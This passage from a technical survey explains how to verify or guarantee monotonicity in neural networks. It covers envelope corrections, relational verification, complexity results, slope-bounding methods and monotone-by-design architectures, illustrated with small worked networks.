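COMET's guarantee comes from a further step that replaces the output of the network f with an upper or lower envelope, without changing the network itself. The upper envelope at x is the maximum of f over all inputs that are no higher than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others. Raising a monotone feature of x only adds inputs to this set, so the maximum cannot fall, and the envelope is monotone for any f. The lower envelope is the minimum of f over all inputs that are no lower than x in the monotone features and equal to x in the others. It is also monotone, because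 raising a monotone feature only removes inputs from the set, so the minimum cannot fall.

For network A on the box from −1 to 3, the envelopes are:

| x | A(x) | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Both envelopes are monotone, but the upper one gives every applicant the same score. An envelope repairs a violation by flattening the function around it, so a large violation can remove much of what the network learned. On a network that is already monotone, such as B, both envelopes equal the network. Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope fits the training data better and report little or no loss of accuracy on their four datasets.

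With several monotone features, the search has to cover all of them together. Suppose two features each take the value 0 or 1, and the network outputs 1 when both are 0 and 0 otherwise. Correcting one feature at a time raises the output to 1 at (1, 0) and (0, 1), because lowering a single feature leads to (0, 0). The output at (1, 1) stays 0, because lowering either feature alone leads to a point where the network outputs 0. The corrected output then falls from 1 to 0 between (1, 0) and (1, 1). A joint search from (1, 1) also reaches (0, 0), so the corrected output at (1, 1) becomes 1.

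Each prediction now requires a solver, but the search is far smaller than one for an arbitrary pair, because one input is given and only the monotone features can vary. On the fuel-economy data, the solver added a few seconds per prediction. The time grew with the size of the network and, much more slowly, with the number of monotone features. A delay of a few seconds is probably acceptable to a lender computing a score, but it is too long for a controller that sets a drone's speed.

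Liu and colleagues use a MILP for almost the same search, to check whether one person's record has a counterexample below it. A reviewer called this check unnecessary because a proof for the whole box covers every record. The check becomes useful when no such proof exists, as COMET shows.

| Method | Guarantee | Cost before use | Cost per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest slope (MILP) | Monotone on the box if the minimum is zero or more | Under 4 seconds for 100 first-layer units | None |
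| Search for any pair (SMT) | Monotone on the box if no pair exists | 48 minutes for the largest drop in one feature | None |
| Retraining on counterexamples | None | Searches for every training example in every epoch | None |
| Envelope | Every corrected prediction respects the rule | None | A few seconds |

The envelope's guarantee depends on the solver as well as the network. If the solver runs out of time and the system falls back on the raw output, the guarantee no longer holds. Using the best value found so far isn't safe either, because the search might stop short for one applicant and not for another. The slope check, by contrast, can stop early once its lower bound reaches zero, since that already proves the slope is never negative.

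### Two copies in one network

General-purpose verifiers usually take a network, a region of inputs and a condition on the output, and try to prove that the condition holds throughout the region. Monotonicity compares two outputs, so it doesn't fit this form directly. It does fit once we join two copies of the network into one. For B, let d be the size of the increase and define

G(x, d) = B(x + d) − B(x)
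= ReLU(2x + 2d) − ReLU(x + d − 1) − ReLU(2x) + ReLU(x − 1).

G is an ordinary ReLU network with two inputs and four hidden units. B is monotone on the box from −1 to 3 exactly when G is never negative for x in the box, d ≥ 0 and x + d ≤ 3. The last condition is a linear inequality, which some tools don't accept as part of the region. It can be removed with one extra ReLU, by replacing x + d with 3 − ReLU(3 − x − d), which equals x + d up to 3 and stays at 3 beyond that. The same construction works at any depth and with any number of features. Wurm uses this two-copy form in classifying the problem, which is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks.

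Verifiers often take a description of a violation and try to show that nothing satisfies it. For monotonicity, the description must require the output to strictly fall from the first input to the second. If it only required that the output not rise, any input x paired with itself would satisfy it, and every network would fail the check.

A good verifier also has to bound the two copies jointly. B's output ranges from 0 to 4 on this box, so a tool that bounds each copy separately can only show that the difference is at least 0 − 4 = −4. Tracking the difference between the copies unit by unit gives a tighter bound. Raising x by d raises the first unit's sum by 2d and the second's by d. ReLU never reverses or enlarges a change, so the first unit's output rises by between 0 and 2d and the second's by between 0 and d. B's output therefore changes by at least −d, which is the sign bound of −1 multiplied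 by the step size. Splitting on the units' states can then raise this bound to zero.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea. Its tool, SABRE, tracks the difference at each unit and splits on the sign of that difference, instead of on whether the unit is on or off in one copy. On 817 problems, it solved more cases in less time than methods that split on single units. Those problems concerned global robustness, which means that a small change anywhere in the box changes the output by no more than a set amount. The approach may help less with monotonicity. In B, the signs of both differences are known from the start, so splitting on them gains nothing, and a proof still depends on which units are on. In deeper layers the signs are often unknown, so the approach could help there, though it remains incomplete.

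### What general verifiers could handle by 2026

The best public evidence comes from an annual competition for verifiers, described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). Up to 2025, the competition's standard format could not express a property about two runs of the same network, so anyone testing monotonicity had to build two copies of the network into one file. The version of the format released in 2026 can express such properties directly.

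The NN4Sys benchmark includes monotonicity properties for networks that estimate how many database records match a query or choose the quality of a video stream. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, proved all 194 properties in the benchmark. The next three tools proved 184, 163 and 121, and no other tool proved more than 37. These totals also include limits on prediction error, which the results don't report separately. The networks have between 33,000 and 37 million parameters, far more than those that Liu and colleagues certified. The same team developed α,β-CROWN and proposed the benchmark.

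A second benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, contains three convolutional networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft components. Seven tools settled all 62 of its properties, proving 45 and refuting 17. Monotonicity is again only one of several kinds of property. Ladner and colleagues describe it as local, meaning that each monotonicity property covers shifts of 5% to 20% from one recorded input.

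The only benchmark devoted to monotonicity first appeared in 2026. It uses 31 networks from ACAS Xu, a family of small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with five inputs and 300 hidden units. Within a limit of about 100 seconds per case, four tools found violations in all 50 cases and a fifth found them in 47. The competition report doesn't describe the rules tested, so it is unclear how large the violations are or whether anyone expected these networks to be monotone. Current tools can quickly refute monotonicity in networks of this size, but since every case has a violation, the benchmark doesn't test whether they can prove it.

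## Why is the exact check hard, and what can be proved more cheaply?

Exact checkers can decide whether some large networks are monotone, but run out of time on some small ones. This is unlikely to change completely, because deciding whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. A checker that was both exact and always fast would also solve a huge family of problems with no known fast method. Faster methods give up completeness by computing only conservative bounds on the slope. These bounds are enough to certify many monotone networks, and the methods return "unknown" for the rest.

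### What co-NP-complete means

A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is in co-NP. To show that a network is not monotone, it is enough to list which units are on and off at each of the two inputs in a counterexample pair. With those states fixed, both outputs are linear in the inputs, so a linear program can find the pair quickly. No one knows of a short proof that works for every "yes" answer. The branch-and-bound proof for B had only a few cases, but the number of cases can grow very quickly as units are added.

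"Complete" means that every other problem in co-NP can be converted into this one in polynomial time. A polynomial-time monotonicity checker would therefore make all of them solvable in polynomial time, which would imply that P = NP. Most computer scientists doubt that.

### From a logical formula to a network

To prove completeness, Wurm turns logical formulas into networks. Take the formula

(p or q) and (not p or q) and (not q).

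Each bracket is a clause, and the formula is satisfiable if some choice of true or false for p and q makes every clause true. This formula is unsatisfiable because the last clause requires q to be false, and the other two then require p to be both true and false. Deciding satisfiability is a standard hard problem, even if no clause has more than three parts.

The network has one input z for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Four ReLU units per variable measure how true p and "not p" are:

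p: 2ReLU(z − ½) − 2ReLU(z − 1)

not p: 2ReLU(½ − z) − 2ReLU(−z)

The value for p is 0 up to z = ½ and then rises to 1 at z = 1. The value for "not p" falls from 1 at z = 0 to 0 at z = ½. Each clause adds up the values of its parts to get s, and caps the result at 1 with ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1). If M is the sum over all m clauses, the network g is

g(z) = ReLU(M(z) − (m − 1)).

When every input is 0 or 1, M counts the true clauses, so g is 1 if the formula is true and 0 otherwise. For inputs between 0 and 1, we can round each input above ½ up to 1 and the rest down to 0. Any part of a clause that had a positive value is true after rounding, so any clause that had a positive value is also true. Since no clause adds more than 1 to M, M is at most the number of clauses that the rounded inputs make true. If the formula is unsatisfiable, that number is at most m − 1, so g is zero everywhere.

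In the example, no truth assignment makes more than two of the three clauses true, so g is always zero. Without the last clause, setting p and q to true satisfies the formula and makes g equal to 1.

The last step adds an input t between 0 and 1 and makes the output

ReLU(g(z) − t).

If g is zero everywhere, the output is always zero, which is monotone. If g(z) = c > 0 for some z, the output falls from c to 0 as t rises from 0 to c. So the network is monotone in t exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable. The network needs only about 4n + 2m units for n variables and m clauses, so translating the formula into a network is fast.

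Wurm (2025), in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, had already proved co-NP-completeness for a broader kind of monotonicity rule, in which the output must not fall from x to y whenever Ax ≤ Ay for a chosen matrix A. That proof uses a network much like g, which is constant when the formula is unsatisfiable. However, g alone is not enough to prove hardness for ordinary monotonicity in one feature, because g can be monotone even when the formula is satisfiable. For the satisfiable formula "p", for example, g rises with its only input. The extra input t solves this, because the output falls in t wherever g is positive.

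### What the result says about trained networks

With sigmoid activations the problem is harder still. Wurm shows that it is at least as hard as every problem in ∀ℝ, a class that contains co-NP. These problems involve deciding whether a condition built from polynomials holds for all real numbers. A curved activation has no short list of on-or-off states that would turn the search for a violation into a linear program. Wurm sees this as the reason existing checkers either handle only piecewise linear networks or are incomplete.

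Both results concern the hardest networks of each size, and the proof uses networks that encode logical formulas. We can't use these results to predict how long a checker will take on a credit model. Liu and colleagues certified networks in seconds, but they had trained those networks to pass the check.

Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian that, even after small random changes to every weight and bias, no sound and complete verifier for ReLU networks runs in polynomial time on average, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP quickly. This suggests that hard networks are not just rare cases that a little noise would remove. But a network built from a formula, even with noise added, is still very different from one trained on loan records, so the difficulty of typical cases remains an empirical question.

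### Intervals for the slope

The simplest cheap method needs no solver. It needs only the range of each unit's sum on the box, which the exact check also computes. If that range includes both signs, the unit is undecided, and its slope can be anything from 0 to 1. For one hidden layer, the smallest conceivable slope of the output is then

(sum of the positive path products through units that are always on) + (sum of the negative path products through units that can be on).

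For B on the box from −1 to 3, both units are undecided, so this gives −1, which is no better than the sign bound. But if we cut the box at 0.5, one unit becomes fixed in each half:

| Piece | Range of 2x | First unit | Range of x − 1 | Second unit | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0.5 | −2 to 1 | undecided | −2 to −0.5 | off | 0 to 2 |
| 0.5 to 3 | 1 to 6 | on | −0.5 to 2 | undecided | 1 to 2 |

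The slope cannot be negative on either piece, so B is monotone on both. It is also monotone on the whole box, because any increase that crosses 0.5 can be split into a step up to 0.5 and a step beyond it. The proof uses no integer variables. A cut anywhere from 0 to 1 works, however large the box. For example, a single cut at 0 is enough on the box from −1,000 to 1,000, where the linear relaxation of the exact check gave −0.999.

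Cutting can also refute monotonicity. If we halve A's box at 1 and then halve the lower part at 0, the piece from 0 to 1 has the first unit off and the second on, so the slope there is exactly −1.

However, the cuts have to be in the right places. For the monotone function 2ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which the exact check can also fail to certify, the interval bound is −1 on any piece with 0 in its interior. If we start with the box [−1, 2] and keep halving, no cut lands exactly on 0, so one piece always fails. The number of pieces can also become very large, since halving the range of each of 20 features once gives more than a million.

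Current verifiers can branch on units as well as on inputs. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that they can bound the resulting parts in parallel on a GPU.

Fixing a unit may not help unless the method also uses what this implies about the input. Suppose we fix B's first unit as off and bound the slope again on the whole box. The second unit still looks undecided, and the bound is still −1. But the first unit is off only if 2x ≤ 0. As *Closing the Loop* explains, a method called β-CROWN brings in such facts through multipliers. For any β ≥ 0, subtracting β·2x cannot lower a quantity when 2x ≤ 0, so

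x − 1 ≤ x − 1 − β·2x.

With β = ½, the right side is −1 for every x. So when the first unit is off, the second is off too, and the slope is 0. When the first unit is on, the slope is at least 2 − 1 = 1, which completes the proof.

### Bounding the slope through several layers

In a deeper network, the method works backwards from the output. Let Yᵣ be the slope of the output with respect to the value of unit r, and let σ′ᵣ be the slope of that unit's activation. One layer further back, the slope with respect to unit k is

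Σᵣ Yᵣ σ′ᵣ wᵣₖ,

where wᵣₖ is the weight from unit k to unit r. Plain interval arithmetic uses the worst value of each factor separately, and the resulting errors build up from layer to layer. Take the network

C(x) = ReLU(ReLU(2x + 5) + ReLU(5 − x) − 12)

on the box from 0 to 3. Both inner units are always on, so C(x) = ReLU(x − 2), which is monotone. The outer unit is undecided, with a slope s between 0 and 1. The slope of C is 2s − s = s, but interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of s as unrelated and gives a range from −1 to 2.

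*RecurJac* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2018) avoids much of this loss. Its algorithm bounds every entry of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. If the sign of Yᵣ is known, the worst value of σ′ᵣ is also known. The algorithm fixes σ′ᵣ at that value, multiplies together the weights on either side of the unit, and repeats on the resulting shallower network. In C, the inner weights combine to 2 − 1 = 1 before the algorithm accounts for s, so the lower bound is 0 and C passes. Where the sign of Yᵣ is unknown, the algorithm uses the worst case.

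This takes polynomial time. Computing one bound on how fast the output can change took 10.5 seconds on a single processor core for a ten-layer image classifier with up to 2,048 units per layer. An earlier method without the recursion took 2.4 seconds.

The bounds get looser as the region grows, because more units become undecided, and depth makes this worse. For 500 images of the digit 1, Zhang and colleagues measured how far from each image they could still prove that the slope in at least one pixel keeps its sign. With two layers there was no limit, but the distance shrank steadily as they increased the depth to ten layers. These networks used leaky ReLU with a multiplier of 0.3, which is large enough for the weights alone to guarantee a sign in some cases. A lender's box is usually much larger than a small neighbourhood of one image, so bounds of this kind are unlikely to certify a deep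 network that was not trained to be monotone.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, improve the case where the sign is unknown. Suppose Y lies between L < 0 and U > 0, and σ′ can be anything from 0 to 1. RecurJac bounds the product Yσ′ by the constants L and U. The newer method uses two straight lines that depend on Y:

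L(U − Y)/(U − L) ≤ Yσ′ ≤ U(Y − L)/(U − L).

If Y lies between −1.5 and 1.5, the gap between these lines is 1.5 everywhere, half the gap between the constants. Shi and colleagues prove that no other straight lines are tighter. Because the bounds depend on Y, errors from different units can also partly cancel in earlier layers.

Even in small networks, bounding can be much faster than solving exactly. Shi and colleagues bounded the largest possible sum of the absolute slopes over all 16 inputs. With 32 units per hidden layer, an exact solver found 12.13 in 16 seconds, and their method gave 12.28 in 7 seconds. With 64 units per layer, the exact solver had reached only an upper bound of 102.64 after 1,000 seconds. Their method gave 17.45 in about 6 seconds, and fixing units one after another lowered this to 16.30 in 14 seconds. When they fix a unit, they require its input sum to be at least a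 tiny distance, such as 10⁻⁹, from zero. This leaves a thin strip of inputs unchecked, so a strict proof should split at exactly zero instead.

They also tested monotonicity directly, on a network that predicts high income from the Adult census data. For each of 100 people, they let one feature vary over its full range in the data and kept the others fixed. The table gives the share of people for whom each method proved that the prediction rises with the feature.

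| Feature | RecurJac | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 32% | 40% |
| Education | 55% | 58% |
| Capital gain | 0% | 5% |
| Capital loss | 4% | 7% |
| Weekly hours | 95% | 98% |

The remaining cases are not necessarily violations, because the test required a lower bound strictly above zero and would also fail on any flat stretch. The test is much easier than certifying a box, since each proof covers a single line through one person's record. On a line, we can usually list all the kinks of a ReLU network and compute the slopes exactly.

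For smooth activations such as tanh and the logistic sigmoid, σ′ is a bell-shaped curve that peaks at zero. RecurJac uses its maximum and minimum over the range of the unit's sum. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) bounds the curve with straight lines. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) also bounds activation slopes this way and multiplies them through the layers with McCormick constraints. The exact check uses the same four inequalities for the product of a slope and an on-or-off variable, but they are only approximate when both factors vary continuously. Both papers verify controllers, which requires bounds on the same partial derivatives as monotonicity does. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) extends branching beyond ReLU, so the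 main parts of a monotonicity checker for smooth networks already exist.

### Covering the box with balls

LipVor, an algorithm by Polo-Molina and colleagues, takes another approach to smooth networks. It evaluates the slope at individual points and uses each value to bound the slope nearby. Suppose we know a Lipschitz constant L for the slope, so the slope changes by at most L per unit of distance. If the slope at a point is d > 0, it is positive at every input closer than d/L. These inputs form a ball around the point, and the network is monotone on the box if such balls cover it.

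ReLU networks have no such L, because their slopes jump. B's slope, for example, jumps from 0 to 2 at x = 0. To get a smooth version of B, replace ReLU with softplus, ln(1 + eᵗ). The slope becomes

2σ(2x) − σ(x − 1),

where σ is the logistic sigmoid. Since σ is never steeper than ¼, this slope changes at a rate of at most 4 × ¼ + 1 × ¼ = 1.25. Five evaluations are enough to cover the box from −1 to 3:

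| x | Slope | Radius | Certified stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.095 | −1 to −0.905 |
| −0.75 | 0.217 | 0.173 | −0.923 to −0.577 |
| 0 | 0.731 | 0.585 | −0.585 to 0.585 |
| 1 | 1.262 | 1.009 | −0.009 to 2.009 |
| 2.5 | 1.169 | 0.935 | 1.565 to 3 |

The certified stretches are short where the slope is small. Below about −1.7 the slope of the smooth version of B is negative, so that version is not monotone on a box that reaches down to −2. B itself is monotone everywhere, so a certificate for one activation does not prove monotonicity for another.

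With several features, it is harder to see whether the balls cover the box. LipVor assigns every input to the nearest evaluated point, which divides the box into flat-sided regions called Voronoi cells. If every ball extends past the farthest corner of its own cell, the balls cover the box. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Evaluate the slope at some starting points. If it is below a small threshold ε > 0 at any of them, report that point as a counterexample.
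2. Compute the Voronoi cells and find the corner of each cell that is farthest from its point.
3. If every ball extends past that corner, certify the network.
4. Otherwise, add one of the corners that failed as a new point and repeat.

LipVor usually picks a corner next to a large ball, where the new ball will probably also be large, and prefers corners that few other balls cover. With a set probability, it instead picks a corner next to the smallest ball, where it is more likely to find a violation. Because of the threshold, a reported counterexample may have a small positive slope, so it does not always show that the network violates monotonicity.

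Polo-Molina and colleagues compute the constant L from the weights by bounding the network's second derivatives layer by layer, using the norm of each weight matrix (the most it can stretch a vector). The bound squares the norm of every matrix after the first, so L can grow quickly with depth, and a larger L makes every ball smaller.

LipVor needs no dataset because its starting points can be anywhere in the box, although the paper starts from training inputs. No finite number of evaluations can establish L, so without the parameters L would have to come from another source, even though the paper presents the method as suitable for any black-box model.

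In the first experiment, Polo-Molina and colleagues trained a network with ten tanh units to predict the temperature of a rod from position and time. Both ends of the rod warm up steadily, so the temperature should rise with time everywhere. The researchers used noisy data and penalized slopes below 0.1 at the training points, and they chose a case where this penalty did not make the network monotone. With L = 17.58, LipVor found its first counterexample after 22 iterations. After 700 iterations, it had found 36 counterexamples and certified 66.2% of the box. The researchers then trained the network further with the penalty also applied at the counterexamples, and LipVor certified the retrained network in 581 iterations. The average test error fell from 0.0166 to 0.0158.

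A second network rates job candidates from four scores given by psychologists, and its rating should rise with each score. It has two hidden layers of five units and a much smaller L of 0.91. Starting from ten points, LipVor certified it in 423 iterations.

The algorithm always stops. Each new point is at least ε/L away from all the earlier ones, so balls of half that radius around the points do not overlap, and only a limited number fit. For n features that each range from 0 to 1, the number of steps N satisfies

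N ≤ (2(L + ε)/(ε√π))ⁿ · Γ(n/2 + 1),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. With the second network's L and ε = 0.1, the limit is about 34,000 steps for four features, far more than the 423 it needed. For ten features with the same L and ε, the limit is about four trillion.

The true number of steps may be far below this limit, but it must also grow quickly with the number of features. Even if every ball had a radius of ½, covering the box would take at least 402 balls with ten features and about 41 million with twenty, by a comparison of volumes. A ball extends equally far in every direction, so LipVor has to place points along even the features that barely affect the slope, while interval methods can handle those features without splitting their ranges.

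## How can a network be built so that it is always monotone?

A network that is monotone by design needs no check after training, and the guarantee usually covers all inputs, not just those in a box. The oldest way to build one is to keep the weights non-negative. Later designs keep the guarantee but train better or can represent more functions, including the one computed by network B, which is monotone but fails the sign test.

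### Non-negative weights

If every weight is zero or more and every activation is non-decreasing, no path is negative and the sign test passes. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) traces this constraint to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. Training can break the constraint because it repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, even if that step takes the weight below zero.

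One solution is to correct the weights afterwards. *Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* (2020) resets negative weights to zero, or to small random numbers, after each step. The other solution is reparameterisation: training adjusts an unrestricted number v, and the network computes the weight w from v with a function that is never negative. The network is then monotone whatever value v takes. Three functions are common, and they behave differently near zero:

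| Weight w | Slope of w in v | Behaviour near zero |
|---|---|---|
| exp(v) | w | The weight shrinks ever more slowly and never reaches zero |
| v² | 2v | Steps become small, and a weight at exactly zero stays there |
| absolute value of v | 1 or −1 | Steps stay large and can bounce back and forth across v = 0 |

*Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) favors squaring the weights over taking their absolute values because squaring is differentiable everywhere, which improves convergence. However, squaring can leave a weight stuck at zero.

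For partial monotonicity, only the first layer has to treat features differently. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, give each feature an indicator. If the indicator is 1, the layer uses the absolute values of that feature's weights, so the output rises with the feature. If it is −1, the layer uses minus the absolute values, so the output falls as the feature rises, which suits a feature such as debt. If it is 0, the weights stay as they are. All later layers have non-negative weights.

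This restricts the free features too, because they pass through the same non-negative later layers. A second layout avoids most of that restriction by sending the free features through an ordinary network first and feeding its outputs into the monotone part. Those outputs are constant when the free features are held fixed, so they can't cause a violation.

Non-negative weights are hard to train. Ordinary training starts from random weights centred on zero, so the positive and negative terms in each sum roughly cancel. Suppose a unit receives 100 inputs of about ½ from sigmoid units, through normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 0.1. The sum is typically about 0.5 in size. If we take the absolute values of the weights, they average 0.08 and the sum is about 4. The slope of the sigmoid at 4 is 0.018, compared with 0.25 at zero. The gradient is multiplied by one such slope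 at each layer on its way back through the network, so the early layers hardly learn.

ReLU has the opposite problem. A layer of 100 units with an average weight of 0.08 multiplies typical values by 8, and the next layer does so again. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) measured both effects in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, using networks with 128 units per layer that had to fit the function x + cos x. With sigmoid units, the average gradient (the slope of the output with respect to the parameters) was 0.0019 with 4 layers and 0.00099 with 10. With ReLU, it was 3.54 with 4 layers and 3,311 with 10. With ReLU6, a version of ReLU that stops rising at 6, every gradient was zero and the network could not learn.

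Choosing the starting weights and biases carefully helps. Sartor and colleagues also suggest batch normalisation with a non-negative scale, which would recentre the sums and preserve monotonicity, but they leave this for future work.

### Minima of maxima

Sill (1998), in *Monotonic Networks*, kept the sign constraint but replaced the usual activations with maxima and minima. The first layer computes linear functions of the features and arranges them in groups. Each group outputs its largest value, and the network outputs the smallest of the group values:

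f(x) = minₖ maxⱼ (wₖⱼ·x + bₖⱼ).

Here k runs over the groups and j over the functions in a group. With non-negative weights, raising a feature cannot lower any of the linear functions. It therefore can't lower the maximum of any group, or the minimum of those maxima. Two groups are enough for B:

B(x) = min(max(0, 2x), max(0, x + 1)).

The first group is smaller between 0 and 1, and the second is smaller above 1. Sill writes each weight as exp(v), which is always positive, so his networks can only approximate the constant 0, which requires a weight of exactly zero.

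At any input, only one linear function is active, meaning that it determines the output. Sill's training procedure updates each function using only the examples for which it is active, then recomputes which function is active for each example. He initialized all the functions close to an ordinary linear fit to the data, with small random differences.

A function that is never active on the training data receives no training signal and will probably remain unused. For example, if we added x − 10 to B's first group, it would always be below max(0, 2x), so no training example could change it unless the other two functions changed first. Igel (2023), in *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks*, calls such units silent. In his experiments, only a small fraction of the units in trained min-max networks were active on test data, so the networks fitted the data with very few linear pieces.

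Igel's remedy is to replace the maximum with a smooth version,

(1/β) ln(exp(βa₁) + … + exp(βaₙ)),

which exceeds the true maximum by at most ln(n)/β. Using −β instead of β gives a smooth minimum. The slope of this expression in each aⱼ is positive, so every linear function learns from every example and the network remains monotone for any β > 0. Training also adjusts β. It starts at about 0.37 in Igel's experiments, where each group has six functions, so the smooth maximum can initially be up to 4.9 too high. A larger β brings it closer to the true maximum.

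Partial monotonicity requires non-negative weights only on the monotone features. Igel also lets these weights depend on the other features, through a second network whose outputs are never negative. In loan scoring, for example, income could then matter more for one type of loan than for another, but a higher income could never lower the score.

### Ordered lookup tables

A lattice is a lookup table that stores output values at the points of a regular grid and interpolates between them. With two features that run from 0 to 1 and a grid point at each corner, the table has four entries, θ₀₀, θ₁₀, θ₀₁ and θ₁₁. The slope in the first feature is

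(1 − x₂)(θ₁₀ − θ₀₀) + x₂(θ₁₁ − θ₀₁).

This is a weighted average of two differences, so the function is monotone in the first feature exactly when neither difference is negative. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (2015) proves a strict version of the rule for any number of features, in which each table entry must be larger than its neighbour below it in each monotone feature. The other features require no conditions.

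With one feature, a lattice is a chain of straight segments. Grid points at −1, 0, 1 and 3 with the values 0, 0, 2 and 4 reproduce B exactly on the box from −1 to 3, and the values never decrease.

The table grows quickly with the number of features. With two grid values per feature, D features need 2ᴰ entries, and monotonicity in every feature takes D·2ᴰ⁻¹ comparisons. For 20 features, that is about a million entries and ten million comparisons. Designers therefore divide the features among many small lattices.

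Deep lattice networks, which You and colleagues introduced in 2017, stack such lattices in layers. As *Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) explains, the whole network is monotone because each layer preserves monotonicity. One-feature lattices, called calibrators, first reshape each feature separately, and linear layers then combine the features. The version in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025) uses one matrix with non-negative weights for the monotone inputs and another with unrestricted weights for the rest. Any output that depends on a monotone feature counts as a monotone input in later layers.

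The original designs need explicit constraints during training to keep the table entries in order. Igel notes that a later variant, the hierarchical lattice layer, can be trained without constraints, although its table still grows exponentially with the number of monotone features.

### ReLU and its reflection

With non-negative weights, ReLU networks can only produce convex functions. Along any one feature, the slope of a convex function never decreases. B's slope drops from 2 to 1 at x = 1, so no such network equals B. What is missing is a unit that raises the output at low inputs and then levels off. The reflection of ReLU does this:

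R(t) = −ReLU(−t) = min(t, 0).

*Learning Monotone Dynamics by Neural Networks* uses both kinds of unit. Together they can represent B with non-negative weights. On inputs up to 3,

B(x) = ReLU(R(x − 3) + R(x − 1) + 4).

| Range of x | R(x − 3) | R(x − 1) | Sum plus 4 | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0 | x − 3 | x − 1 | 2x | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 1 | x − 3 | x − 1 | 2x | 2x | 2 |
| 1 to 3 | x − 3 | 0 | x + 1 | x + 1 | 1 |
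| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Every weight is 1, so both path products are 1 and S = P = 2. The sign test certifies this version, although the original B fails it. The two networks compute the same function up to x = 3, so a network that computes a monotone function can fail the sign test because of how it represents that function.

When x is above 3, the new network stays at 4 while B continues to rise. The unit R(x − 3) serves only to pass x through unchanged, and any higher limit would also work. If a direct connection from the input replaces this unit, the network becomes ReLU(x + R(x − 1) + 1), which equals B everywhere.

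Runje and Shankaranarayana divide the units of each layer into three groups. The first uses ReLU or a similar convex function, the second uses its reflection, and the third uses a bounded function built from the other two. For ReLU, the bounded function clips its input to the range from −1 to 1. Their proof that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function relies only on the bounded units. In their experiments, however, networks with mostly the other two kinds of unit trained more easily and gave better results. The design adds no parameters, but the designer must choose how many units go in each group.

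Sartor and colleagues show that the bounded units are unnecessary if the layers alternate between ReLU and its reflection. They also show that ReLU alone is enough if the weights are non-positive. Writing out the reflections in B makes the reason clear:

B(x) = ReLU(4 − ReLU(3 − x) − ReLU(1 − x)).

This is an ordinary ReLU network, and it again equals B up to x = 3. The weights into and out of the two inner units are all −1, so each path contains two negative weights, whose product is 1. In general, a network with an even number of layers, non-positive weights and a non-decreasing activation is monotone.

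Training can easily fail here, for example if all the biases start at zero. If the inputs are all positive, every sum in the first layer is negative and ReLU turns it into zero. If the inputs are all negative, the first layer's outputs are positive, but the second layer turns them into zero. In both cases, later layers receive no information about the inputs, so the biases need careful starting values.

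The design that Sartor and colleagues recommend removes the constraint on the weights and lets the sign of each weight choose the activation. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights of a layer and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The layer computes

W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b.

The first term rises with x because σ never decreases. The second term also rises, because σ(−x) falls as x rises and is multiplied by a negative weight. The layer is therefore monotone for every choice of weights. An alternative form, σ(W⁺x + b) − σ(W⁻x + b), is monotone for the same reason.

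Network A shows the effect. Its hidden sums are 2x − 4 and x, and its output weights are 1 and −1. If we apply the switch in the output layer, −ReLU(x) becomes −ReLU(−x), and the output is

ReLU(2x − 4) − ReLU(−x).

The slope is now 1 for inputs below 0, zero between 0 and 2, and 2 above 2. This function differs from A, but it is monotone. To stay monotone throughout training, the network also needs the switch or a sign constraint in its first layer, because otherwise a hidden weight could become negative.

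Because the weights can have either sign, standard starting values work reasonably well. In the test with x + cos x, the average gradient was 0.010 with 4 layers and 1.259 with 10, a much smaller range than for non-negative weights with ReLU. The layer needs a second matrix multiplication, but Sartor and colleagues noticed no slowdown. Free features can again pass through an ordinary network before entering the monotone part.

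### A bounded slope plus a linear term

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, allow negative slopes but limit their size, and then add a linear term that cancels them. Let g be a network whose slope in every feature lies between −k and k. The function

f(x) = g(x) + k × (sum of the monotone features)

has a slope between 0 and 2k in each monotone feature. To make a feature free, the designer simply leaves it out of the sum. Its slope can then have either sign, but it still has to lie between −k and k.

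If no activation has a slope larger than 1 in size, the slope of g in feature i is at most Pᵢ, the path sum from the sign test. One scheme that Nolte and colleagues describe amounts to limiting the size of each first-layer weight to k and the total size of the weights into each later unit to 1, which keeps every Pᵢ at or below k. In their experiments, training worked best when they limited the sum of absolute values in each column of a weight matrix separately, so that one column at its limit did not shrink the others.

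The bound has to apply to each feature separately. If training limited only the length of the vector of slopes to k, the network could not represent a score that does not depend on two of the monotone features. That score needs g to have a slope of −k in both features, which gives a vector of length 1.41k.

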